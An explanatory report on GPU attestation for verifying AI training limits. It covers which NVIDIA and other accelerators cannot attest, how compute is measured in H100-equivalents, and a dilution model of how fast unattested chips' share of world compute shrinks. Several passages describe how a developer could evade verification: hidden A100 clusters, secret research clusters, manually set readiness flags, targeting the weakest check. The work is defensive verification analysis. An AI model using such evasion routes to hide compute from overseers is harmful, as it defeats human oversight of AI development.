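# Older GPUs Without Attestation: How Fast Their Share of AI Computing Power Shrinks, and What That Proves

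## What attestation proves and why older accelerators are a problem for it

Attestation lets a computing device produce signed evidence of what it is and how it is configured. Several makers of AI chips now offer it, but older chips, including NVIDIA's V100 and A100, cannot do it. A check on how a developer trained an AI model therefore cannot cover these older chips if it relies on attestation. A government might want such a check to enforce a limit on large training runs at home, or to find out whether a rival government is keeping to one.

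One way to deal with the older chips is to wait for them to matter less. The sunset argument is that chips that cannot attest will soon amount to very little, because the world's stock of AI computing power grows quickly and owners eventually scrap old hardware. Whether this is right depends on several separate facts about chips and on what "very little" means.

### Accelerators, training runs and the H100-equivalent

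An accelerator is a chip built or used for AI computation, such as an NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), a Google Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), or a gaming PC's graphics card. In a training run, a developer feeds large quantities of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The largest runs use thousands of accelerators for weeks or months.

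Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The sum is simple:

size of run = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Regulators care about this total because it is a rough guide to what the finished model can do. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to runs above a set size, as did a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

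Chips differ greatly in speed, so simply counting them is not much use. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. An A100 counts as about 0.32. These are theoretical peak speeds, and Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy for real performance, but it lets old and new chips be added together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100e.

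### What the signed evidence contains

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It calls the device the Attester and its signed output Evidence. A Verifier compares the Evidence with reference values for a known good configuration, then passes the result to a Relying Party, whoever must decide whether to trust the device.

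In one example, a machine starts up in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) before running it, and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. Each stage signs for the next, which gives the Verifier a chain of measurements that begins in hardware. The signing key matters most, because if the manufacturer can confirm that it belongs to one of its real chips, the Verifier has good reason to think that the Evidence did not come from malware or a program pretending to be a chip.

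*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use (while it is being processed) by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE gives some assurance that unauthorised parties can neither read the data inside nor alter the data or the code. The consortium says these parties can include system administrators and the infrastructure's owner. This helps with verification because the machine's owner is often the one with a reason to cheat.

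A good start-up state does not show how much computation a chip later does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes signed measurements of the computation a chip does during a training run, which an inspector could add up and compare with a legal threshold. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a more detailed check, in which a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Attestation would show that the chip was running that firmware, and inspectors would match the copies against the developer's training records.

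Attestation can fail. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that commercial designers do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Even if attestation worked perfectly, older chips would still be a problem because they do not attest.

### The trouble with "no other chips"

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s, all of which attest, and an unknown number of A100s left over from earlier projects. The developer claims that the H100s did all of its training. Inspectors receive 10,000 valid reports with signed measurements of the work, and the measurements add up to the declared total.

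The inspectors now have solid evidence that particular chips, in a particular configuration, did a certain amount of work. That evidence doesn't show that this was all the work done, because an A100 sends them nothing whether it spent the past three months training a model or sitting unplugged.

| A100s the developer holds | Their computing power | Unattested share of the developer's total | Valid reports received |
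|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 H100e | 0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 320 H100e | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 H100e | 24% | 10,000 |
| 31,250 | 10,000 H100e | 50% | 10,000 |

The last column is the same in every row. In the bottom row, the developer has twice the computing power it declared, but the evidence looks the same as an honest developer's.

Random checks can detect tampering with little testing, but they only cover chips on a list, so inspecting the attested chips more closely does not help find unlisted ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers an attacker who tries to slip *n* doctored chips through a factory that tests a random fraction *p* of its output. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 doctored chips and a test rate of one in a thousand, that is 63%. For chips on nobody's list,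 *p* is zero, so the chance of catching one is zero however many there are.

The more familiar uses of attestation avoid this difficulty. In many of the cases that Birkholz and colleagues describe, someone requests access to something, such as a network or a set of health records, and is refused if their device cannot attest. A developer hiding a training run on its own A100s is not asking anyone for access, so it loses nothing by failing to provide evidence unless some outside rule penalizes it.

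*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of large-scale computing power are accurate and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in data centres they know about or in ones they have never found. Old chips are a problem in both places. A rack of A100s in a known data centre can have every serial number on a register and still produce no signed record of what it ran. A rack could also be running in a warehouse that no inspector has visited.

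Baker and colleagues add that a rational cheater will target whichever check is least likely to catch a violation, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. In the example, better attestation on the H100s improves the check that was already strong.

A developer who wants to show only how it used certain chips can skip some of these checks. One tool for this is partial re-running, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes as a use for registries of chip activity. A data-centre operator reports a workload in enough detail that a data centre trusted by both sides can repeat it and confirm the match. If the confirmed workloads account for all of a chip's time, the chip had none left for a forbidden run. Shavit uses similar reasoning when he proposes identifying the runs that took place as part of showing that a forbidden run did not.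 Because this works only for chips whose time inspectors can account for, his plan also needs someone to monitor the supply chain so that nobody can build up a second, uncounted stock.

Chips can also contribute to a model without taking part in its final training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the possibility that a developer does prohibited research on a secret cluster, then carries out its large-scale training on monitored machines. Every chip in the large run could produce a truthful attestation. The secret research may need far fewer chips than the large run, and the fewer it needs, the more precisely inspectors have to count the missing chips.

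Attestation alone therefore cannot establish the negative claim that no other chips contributed. Inspectors also need an upper bound on the computing power that sends no evidence, though the bound does not have to be zero. If they could show that the developer held at most 1,000 A100s, they would know that no more than about 3% of its computing power was unattested, and they could decide whether to accept that. They might get such a bound by counting chips through purchase records, registers and inspections. According to the sunset argument, they can also get one by waiting, because older GPUs' share of computing power shrinks over time.

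### The sunset argument, in two versions

Shavit's paper contains an early statement of it. Manufacturers had by 2023 sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that his plan required, and governments might be unable to upgrade those chips or even find them. He offered one reason for hope: "These older chips' importance may gradually decrease with Moore's Law." (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Written out in full, the argument runs:

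1. Unattested accelerators stop shipping, and every new accelerator attests.
2. The world's total computing power keeps growing.
3. Old accelerators leave service, because they fail or because their owners retire them.
4. What remains is too small to matter.

Conclusion: inspectors can tolerate unattested accelerators, because the importance of these chips will soon fade without anyone intervening.

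The fourth premise can mean two things. In the share version of the argument, the old chips become a negligible fraction of all computing power. In the capability version, they become too weak, in absolute terms, to build anything that matters.

If the developer holds 1,000 unattested A100s and expands from 10,000 attested H100s to 100,000, the unattested share of its computing power drops from about 3% to 0.3%. But the A100s can still perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at the same 40% utilisation, as they could before the expansion.

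The two versions also depend on different premises. The share version relies almost entirely on the first two. Epoch AI notes that shipments have grown so fast that the last two years' chips would make up a large majority of the world's stock even if chips lasted forever, so retirement hardly matters. For the capability version, retirement matters more than almost anything else, because adding a new chip in one building doesn't make an old chip in another any less capable. Better training methods add to the problem by letting a developer get more out of the same 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues list more efficient algorithms and faster, more plentiful chips among the reasons violations will become easier over time.

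Right after his remark about Moore's law, Shavit concedes that unmonitored chips set an implicit lower bound on the size of training run his system can reliably detect. That bound is an amount of computation, so faster new chips do not lower it.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) later put numbers on the share version in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development (work on the most advanced models) 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches, or later if growth slows. The standard for usefulness rises over time, so a chip can fall below it and still do everything it could do when new.

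Which version matters depends on the inspectors' aim. If they want to monitor whoever is training the most advanced models, the share version may be enough. Aarne and Petrie defend this aim, arguing that developers with the most computing power are likely to stay ahead and can use their lead to prepare defences, so governing the "ever-moving frontier" will probably be enough. If inspectors want to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, a small share gives little assurance, and the capability version has to hold.

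Each premise can be tested separately. Testing the first takes product documentation, sales data and information about settings, since an accelerator whose owner leaves attestation switched off is also unattested. This premise is easy to underrate. If 10% of new computing power kept shipping without attestation, and those chips lasted as long as the others, the unattested share would approach 10% and stay there, however fast the total grew. Sales estimates help test the second premise, and records of failure, resale and scrapping help test the third. If A100s lasted ten years, that would seriously weaken the capability version of the argument but barely affect the share version. Before data can test the fourth premise, someone has to choose the percentage, or the number of FLOP, below which the remaining chips no longer matter.

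## Which accelerators cannot attest and which only have the feature switched off

An accelerator's age is a poor guide to whether it attests, although the sunset argument starts from the premise that every new one does. An A100 from 2020 cannot attest. An H100 can, but its owner may never have switched the feature on. A GB300 rack is newer than either, but it may lack a part that attestation depends on. The easiest way to tell these cases apart is to follow NVIDIA's attestation process step by step and see where each system fails.

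### The chain on an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA describes the first three steps below in a 2023 technical post on the H100. It adds the other two in a July 2026 post on Blackwell, the next GPU generation.

1. **Key.** During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private signing key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, and no software, firmware or host machine can read it.
2. **Certificate.** NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate for it. A verifier checks the certificate against NVIDIA's certificate authority, which confirms that NVIDIA made the chip, and then checks that NVIDIA has not revoked it.
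3. **Report.** As the GPU starts up, it takes cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings and signs them.
4. **Reference values.** A verifier compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's list of known good ones. NVIDIA runs an online service for this.
5. **CPU evidence.** The CPU in the same server supplies signed measurements of its own TEE, and the verifier checks both sets together.

The CPU also matters, because a GPU takes its work from a driver, a program that runs on the CPU. If the owner can rewrite the driver or swap the job, a genuine report from the GPU is weak evidence of what the GPU did afterwards. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) therefore lists a suitable CPU as a requirement. An Intel CPU must support Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and an AMD CPU must support Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). With either feature,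 the driver and the job run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the real one, and the server's operator cannot read its memory.

NVIDIA designed all this for customers who rent computers from people they don't fully trust, and an arms-control inspector has somewhat different needs. According to NVIDIA's 2026 post, the check typically happens once, at start-up. NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters in its full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what a job is doing. An inspector who wanted a signed tally of computation would probably need new firmware from NVIDIA. A rival government might also not want to trust NVIDIA's servers. A verifier can run the comparison locally instead, but NVIDIA warns that local data on revoked certificates can go stale.

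The table sorts the main products by where the chain breaks.

| Class | Products | Where the chain breaks | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot attest | V100 | No hardware root of trust or attested start-up | Replacement |
| Cannot attest | A100 | NVIDIA built a prototype but lists no supported version | Replacement, in practice |
| Cannot attest | Consumer graphics cards | NVIDIA lists no supported version | Replacement, in practice |
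| Switched off | H100, H200, HGX B200 and HGX B300 with a suitable CPU | The owner has not enabled the mode | Settings, plus firmware and driver updates |
| No TEE in the host CPU | H100 or H200 in a server whose CPU lacks a usable TEE | No CPU evidence | A new host server, or sometimes a CPU update |
| No TEE in the host CPU | GB200 and GB300 racks | The Grace CPU lacks Arm's TEE technology | Probably replacement, unless NVIDIA supports another method |
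| Other makers | Google TPU, Amazon Trainium, AMD Instinct, Huawei Ascend | Varies by model, so inspectors must check each one | Depends on the maker |

### Chips that cannot produce the evidence

Older NVIDIA chips do have some security features. The V100 authenticates its firmware, so it can detect a corrupted or altered copy. The next two designs, Turing and Ampere (the A100's generation), added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's operation to make it misbehave. Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, was the first to have a root of trust on the chip and a start-up process that produces measurements for someone else to check.

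A V100 can therefore block bad firmware, but it cannot attest anything to an inspector. No software update can add a hardware root of trust to a chip that lacks one, so the only fix is to replace the chip.

The A100 is a closer case, because its generation, Ampere, could apparently manage part of the attestation process. In *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether anything besides the H100 could attest. The reply was that a feature called Ampere Protected Memory had used SPDM, the protocol with which NVIDIA's GPUs set up a secure session and deliver their reports, but that it was "more of a proof-of-concept lead up to Hopper CC". A forum reply is weaker evidence than a product manual, but NVIDIA's current documents are consistent with it as far as they go. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which lists hardware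 the company has validated for one form of confidential computing, includes Hopper and Blackwell products but nothing from Ampere. The prototype makes no practical difference to an A100's owner, because NVIDIA would have to revive it, finish it and support it on chips that it has long since superseded.

Consumer graphics cards are also missing from the list. For cards older than Hopper, the reason is probably the same as for the A100. The absence of the newest gaming cards is harder to explain, because they use the Blackwell architecture, and NVIDIA supports confidential computing on one Blackwell card for servers, the RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA may have chosen not to offer the feature to gamers. If so, it could in theory offer it later, but until then an inspector can get no more evidence from a gaming PC than from a V100.

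### Hopper and Blackwell servers with the mode off

An H100 has three basic settings. In CC-Off, which NVIDIA calls standard operation, no confidential computing features are active. CC-On activates them all. CC-DevTools works like CC-On but keeps the performance counters on, so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. Whoever controls the host machine picks the setting by sending the GPU a command and resetting it.

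According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), a GPU in DevTools mode fails attestation, which is what an inspector would want. But CC-On doesn't force anyone to attest. According to the same notes, the driver blocks work until someone sets a "ready" flag. NVIDIA's attestation software can set the flag after a successful check, but a user can also set it by hand, so a GPU can run in full confidential mode without ever having sent anyone a report.

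The software also arrived later than the chip. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, an index of the company's technical posts, dates early access to July 2023 and general access on the H100 to April 2024. Owners of older H100s don't need to replace them, because the key is already in the chip, but they do need recent enough firmware, a matching driver and a suitable CPU. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes also give minimum firmware versions for the H20 and H800, which it designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. So Hopper chips in Chinese data centres could also attest, if their owners agreed.

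For this class, a rule requiring owners to turn the feature on might be enough for a small job on one GPU. Large training runs are harder because thousands of GPUs have to exchange data constantly, and confidential mode interferes with that.

In the August 2025 release, the standard mode allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. To use several Hopper GPUs together, an owner needed a separate mode called Protected PCIe, which worked only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that connect them. In this mode, NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, to improve performance. That should worry an inspector more than a cloud customer, because the suspect owns the server and has access to internal wiring that few intruders could tap. Nertney and Mandakolathur state explicitly that the design is not meant to defend against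 sophisticated physical attacks.

Connections between servers are a bigger obstacle. The release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing. This feature lets a network card move data directly into and out of a GPU's memory, and large clusters use it to synchronize their GPUs. Without it, data must go through the CPU's memory, where confidential mode adds a further delay. The CPU and GPU cannot read each other's protected memory, so they exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. In 2023 NVIDIA measured the resulting speed at about 4 gigabytes per second, a rate at which filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes 20 seconds.

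Blackwell removes some of these limits. NVIDIA's 2026 post describes confidential computing across up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 boards, with NVLink encrypted. The post also reports that turning the mode on reduced output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5% in tests of a large language model on a B300 system, depending on the number and length of simultaneous requests. That reduction is small, but the tests covered only inference (running a finished model) on one type of server. They don't show how much confidential mode would slow a training run spread over a thousand servers.

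Nobody appears to have published a count of how many capable GPUs run with the mode on, but indirect evidence suggests the number is low. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it was among the first to verify a production deployment of confidential computing on HGX B200 systems. The announcement is a press release and may exaggerate, but Corvex could hardly have made this claim if most of its competitors had already done the same. VentureBeat reports a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. Those figures aren't specific to GPUs, so they can't serve as an estimate for them. In the same survey, 84% of respondents reported difficulties with validating attestation.

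A government could get the mode switched on fairly quickly by making it compulsory, at least for work that fits inside one server. For large Hopper clusters, the government would also have to wait for NVIDIA to lift the networking limits, or accept slower training.

### Capable GPUs behind the Grace CPU

NVIDIA sells its data-centre GPUs in two main forms. An HGX board holds eight GPUs, and server makers normally pair it with Intel or AMD CPUs. An NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs that work together almost as one machine. In the Blackwell versions, GB200 and GB300, the rack's 36 CPUs are NVIDIA's own Arm-based Grace chips.

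Arm's counterpart to TDX and SEV is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which Grace lacks. A reply in another NVIDIA forum thread, *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, explains that NVIDIA locked Grace's design before Arm had fully ratified CCA, and that getting the chip to market mattered more than waiting. The user who asked had already noted that without CCA, a Grace system could not use the confidential computing features of its attached GPU.

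The gap seems to be in the hardware, so a software update could not add CCA. NVIDIA's formal documents are consistent with this. Nertney and Mandakolathur name only Intel and AMD hosts. *Supported Platforms* lists certain CPUs from those two companies as validated, but no Arm CPU. Another version of *Supported Platforms* adds the HGX B300 to the GPUs but still doesn't list Grace, GB200 or GB300. These lists cover confidential containers, which are packaged applications that each run in a protected virtual machine, so a product's absence doesn't prove that it cannot attest in some other way.

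*Secure AI*, a marketing page from the large server maker Supermicro, is evidence on the other side. It claims that both the HGX B300 and the GB300 NVL72 support NVIDIA's confidential computing. But it cites Intel TDX or AMD SEV for the CPU's part, and the GB300 rack has neither an Intel nor an AMD host CPU. Supermicro may have written the claim about its HGX servers and extended it to the rack without checking.

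In a second forum thread that is harder to dismiss, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that combines an Arm CPU with a Blackwell GPU, supports confidential computing. The reply was that it does not. Asked whether this applied to all Grace-Blackwell chips, including the GB200, the respondent wrote, "This is specific to the GB10" (the Spark's chip). Taken at face value, that means the GB200 does support it. This is hard to reconcile with the reply in the other thread, unless the respondent meant only that the GB200's GPUs have the feature built in, or NVIDIA had some method that doesn't need CCA.

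NVIDIA advertises Vera Rubin, the successor to Grace Blackwell, as having the company's "first rack-scale trusted execution environment", which implies that GB300 racks do not have one. This does not rule out a smaller protected environment covering a few GPUs within a GB300 rack.

On balance, GB200 and GB300 racks lack a complete attestation chain in the documented configurations. A contradictory forum reply and a confused marketing page are not enough to show otherwise. An inspector should count these racks as unattested until NVIDIA publishes a supported configuration and someone demonstrates it.

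The racks might still offer partial evidence. Their GPUs are Blackwell chips and presumably carry fused keys like those on an HGX board, so if NVIDIA allowed it, each GPU could sign a report of its own identity and firmware. The report would help an inspector count chips by showing that a particular GPU exists and is genuine, but it would not show the commands the host had sent to the GPU.

Changing the host is realistic in some other systems, such as those with an H100 on a plug-in card, which the owner can move to a server with a suitable CPU. Some H100 owners may need to do this, because not every recent Intel CPU qualifies. In 2023, NVIDIA noted that TDX on Intel's Sapphire Rapids CPUs was in early access for selected customers only, and its current container list includes the two later generations, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, but not Sapphire Rapids. In a GB200 or GB300 rack,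 Grace and the GPUs share circuit boards, so changing the host means replacing the boards and the expensive GPUs on them.

### What Confidential Bare-Metal covers

A new NVIDIA product, Confidential Bare Metal, might change this. A server runs "bare metal" when its operating system works directly on the hardware, with no virtual machines in between. NVIDIA launched the product on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026). It lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers belonging to cloud companies and other businesses, while protecting the model and the data.

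On its confidential computing page, NVIDIA describes an option in which AI labs and other model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves", with the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA also offers confidential containers and confidential virtual machines, but the first option looks like a better fit for large AI developers, who usually rent whole servers and have little use for software that divides a server among customers.

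It might also suit Grace. TDX and SEV protect virtual machines, so a method without virtual machines presumably needs another way to establish what the host is running. If that method didn't depend on the CPU having a TEE of the usual kind, NVIDIA could perhaps extend it to installed GB200 and GB300 racks through software. This is speculation. NVIDIA's definition doesn't specify a host CPU or a rack, so it doesn't establish that the product covers racks already in service. For supported combinations of GPU and CPU, the company refers customers to its platform lists.

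Even if it does, inspectors could not leave the checking to the model owner, who is the party with something to hide in an inspection. Confidential Bare-Metal protects the model owner from the company that runs the data centre, and it gives the owner full control of the machine and responsibility for verifying it. Signed evidence is still useful to an outsider, since the owner cannot forge NVIDIA's signatures. But the inspector would need to receive the reports directly, and would need reference values for the owner's software as well as for NVIDIA's firmware.

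### What Vera Rubin changes

The Vera Rubin NVL72 closes the gap in new hardware. It replaces Grace with the new Vera CPU, and NVIDIA describes a single security domain that covers all 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus, the wiring that carries data between chips. For comparison, the largest confidential system in NVIDIA's description of Blackwell has eight GPUs.

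These racks are already in use. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* quotes NVIDIA executive Ian Buck as saying the company makes more than 1,000 of them a month, which would be at least 72,000 GPUs. Buck also described a new server that uses Vera CPUs as hosts for Blackwell GPUs, so NVIDIA is evidently willing to combine its new host with its older GPU design. But that server is a new product and does not help the owner of a GB300 rack.

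Vera Rubin also changes the start date for the sunset argument. If Grace Blackwell racks cannot attest, the stock of computing power without a working chain has kept growing since 2023 and will keep growing for as long as NVIDIA ships those racks. In that case, the argument cannot start from 2023, when NVIDIA released the first attestation software for the H100, as it might if only GPUs mattered. The racks are also powerful and nearly new, so their owners have little reason to scrap them soon.

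### Chips from other makers

NVIDIA cannot issue certificates or supply reference firmware values for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, AMD's Instinct GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Each maker would have to provide its own complete attestation chain. Support can also differ between generations of the same product, as it does between the A100 and the H100, so an inspector has to check the current documentation for each model and then ask for a demonstration on a machine.

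General claims about a company's approach to security don't establish whether a particular accelerator can attest. VentureBeat, for example, contrasts NVIDIA's confidential computing with AMD's preference for open standards in its Helios rack. Those standards govern how chips connect to one another, so the comparison doesn't show whether an Instinct GPU can sign a report about itself.

When NVIDIA certifies an H100 in someone else's data centre, the company vouching for the chip is separate from the one using it. Google and Amazon, however, use chips they design themselves, and Google trains its own models on its TPUs. If Google certified a TPU's key, inspectors would have to take the word of the developer they were inspecting, unless an outsider had watched the keys go into the chips or audited the process. Governments face a similar problem, since American inspectors might be reluctant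 to rely on Huawei's certificates, and Chinese inspectors on NVIDIA's.

Large developers often use chips from several makers. If a developer has a TPU cluster with no attestation that an inspector can accept, the whole cluster counts toward the unattested share, even if Google built it last month.

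## How growth in total computing power shrinks the unattested share

The unattested share of the world's computing power can fall even if no one scraps a chip, because new chips that can attest add to the total. If some of the new chips cannot attest, the share falls more slowly and can even rise.

### The dilution formula

Four quantities determine next year's share:

- *s* is the unattested share today.
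- *g* is the factor by which total computing power grows in a year, so *g* = 2 means that it doubles.
- *r* is the attrition rate, the fraction of existing computing power that leaves service in a year.
- *u* is the fraction of newly added computing power that is unattested.

Suppose that today's total is 100 units, with *s* = 10%, *g* = 2.6, *r* = 10% and *u* = 5%. A year later the total is 260 units. Of the original 100, 90 are still in service, and 9 of those are unattested. The other 170 units must be new, and 5% of them, or 8.5 units, are unattested. That makes 17.5 unattested units out of 260, or 6.7%. In general:

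next year's share = [(1 − *r*)*s* + *u*(*g* − 1 + *r*)] / *g*

The term (1 − *r*)*s* is the old unattested computing power still in service. The term *g* − 1 + *r* is all the new computing power, which covers both growth and the replacement of retired chips. The formula assumes that attested and unattested chips retire at the same rate. If unattested chips retire faster because they are older, their share falls somewhat faster.

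Subtracting *u* from both sides shows where the share is heading:

next year's share − *u* = (*s* − *u*) × (1 − *r*) / *g*

As long as the total is growing, the gap between the share and *u* shrinks every year. In the example, it shrinks to about 35% of its previous size each year, so the share goes from 10% to 6.7%, then 5.6%, then 5.2%. The share approaches 5% but never drops below it. If every new chip attests, *u* is zero and the share falls towards zero. If *u* is higher than today's share, the share rises towards *u*, and it rises faster when the total grows faster.

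When *u* is zero, the share halves every ln 2 / ln(*g* / (1 − *r*)) years. With no attrition, this is the time the total takes to double.

| Yearly growth of the total | Halving time, no attrition | Halving time, 10% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 7.0 months | 6.4 months |
| 2.6× | 8.7 months | 7.8 months |
| 1.3× | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| None | Never | 6.6 years |

If total computing power grows 3.3× a year, scrapping a tenth of the old chips every year makes their share halve less than three weeks sooner, because growth causes nearly all of the decline. At 1.3× a year, the same scrapping makes it halve about nine months sooner, so how long chips last matters much more to anyone who expects growth to slow.

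### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI got the 3.3× figure by fitting a trend to the computing power that chipmakers have sold each quarter since 2022. The 90% confidence interval is 2.7× to 4.1×, which gives halving times of about eight months and six months. The trend measures growth in quarterly sales, while *g* in the formula is growth in the total stock. This makes little difference if sales grow at a steady rate, because the stock soon grows at the same rate.

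Sales did not grow at a steady rate, though. Epoch AI later estimated that quarterly additions grew roughly 6× a year in 2023, when the H100 arrived in volume, but have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The 3.3× trend therefore includes a surge that has ended. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock's total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6× between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which is a better value to use for *g* now. Over three years, the stock would grow about 18-fold at 2.6× a year and 36-fold at 3.3×.

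Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It could reflect a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

The growth rate also gives an up-to-date total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, and estimates roughly 20 million by the end of that year. Multiplying 12 million by the annual growth factor of 2.6 gives about 31 million H100e by mid-2026. This result is rough because both inputs are rounded, but it fits the end-of-2025 estimate reasonably well.

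Li's analysis found that capacity for agentic inference (inference for long, multi-step tasks) grew faster, at 4.6× over the same year. This measure accounts for a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. An inspector worried about AI services running on old chips could reasonably use it, and would find that the old chips' share halves in under six months. The 2.6× figure is more relevant to an inspector worried about the total FLOP of training runs.

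### What could slow the growth

Limits on spending could slow this growth. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, they would therefore add about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, and the total would eventually grow at that rate too, as in the third row of the table above.

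If spending stayed flat, growth in total computing power would slow over several years, because recent purchases are so large compared with the existing stock. Chipmakers sold about 19 million H100e in the year to mid-2026. With flat spending, they would sell about 25 million in the following year, and the total would grow 1.8×, from 31 million to 56 million. Even in the fourth year, it would grow by about 1.4×. Flat spending would therefore weaken the share version of the sunset argument gradually, and the share of today's old chips would still fall by almost half in the first year.

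There is no sign of a freeze so far. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. But all of them except Microsoft now spend more on capital projects than they take in from their operations, so continued growth depends partly on lenders and investors. Weak demand seems less likely to be the problem, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

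Electricity could be a tighter limit than money. If the stock grew by another 2.6× from 31 million H100e, data centres would have to hold about 50 million more. A B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, provides about 2.5 H100e and draws up to 1,200 watts. At that efficiency, the new chips would need about 24 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so the total would be nearly 50 gigawatts of new demand in one year. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites a Stanford University estimate that all the world's AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. Chips would have to become far more efficient for power not to be a constraint. Local opposition could add to the difficulty, since many candidates in the US elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centres.

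Memory supply is another possible bottleneck. NVIDIA raised the memory on each GPU from 80 gigabytes in the H100 to 141 in the H200, and added roughly 100 gigabytes between the B200 and the B300. If memory makers cannot keep up, NVIDIA cannot ship as many GPUs.

Power and memory shortages would probably have opposite effects on old chips. An A100 provides about 0.8 H100e per kilowatt and a B200 about 2.1, so owners who are short of power have a good reason to replace their A100s. If a memory shortage keeps them from getting new GPUs, they have a good reason to keep the old ones. A memory shortage could therefore lower both *g* and *r*, which is the worst combination for the share version.

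### Counting the A100s and A800s

We can estimate the number of NVIDIA's older data-centre chips from Epoch AI's quarterly sales table. The A800 belongs in the count because it is a version of the A100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules on sales to China.

NVIDIA does not publish unit sales by model, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. It divides NVIDIA's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among GPU models, using executives' remarks on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the A100, the estimated price is $10,000 to $15,000. In the second quarter of 2022, for example, about $2.7 billion of revenue at around $12,000 per chip gives about 226,000 A100s.

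NVIDIA sold about 896,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s in 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. That is 1.02 million chips, almost three-quarters of them sold in 2022. At about 0.32 H100e each, they amount to 0.32 million H100e. The total could be as low as 0.25 million or as high as 0.42 million H100e if the estimates were off in the same direction every quarter by as much as Epoch AI's 90% intervals allow.

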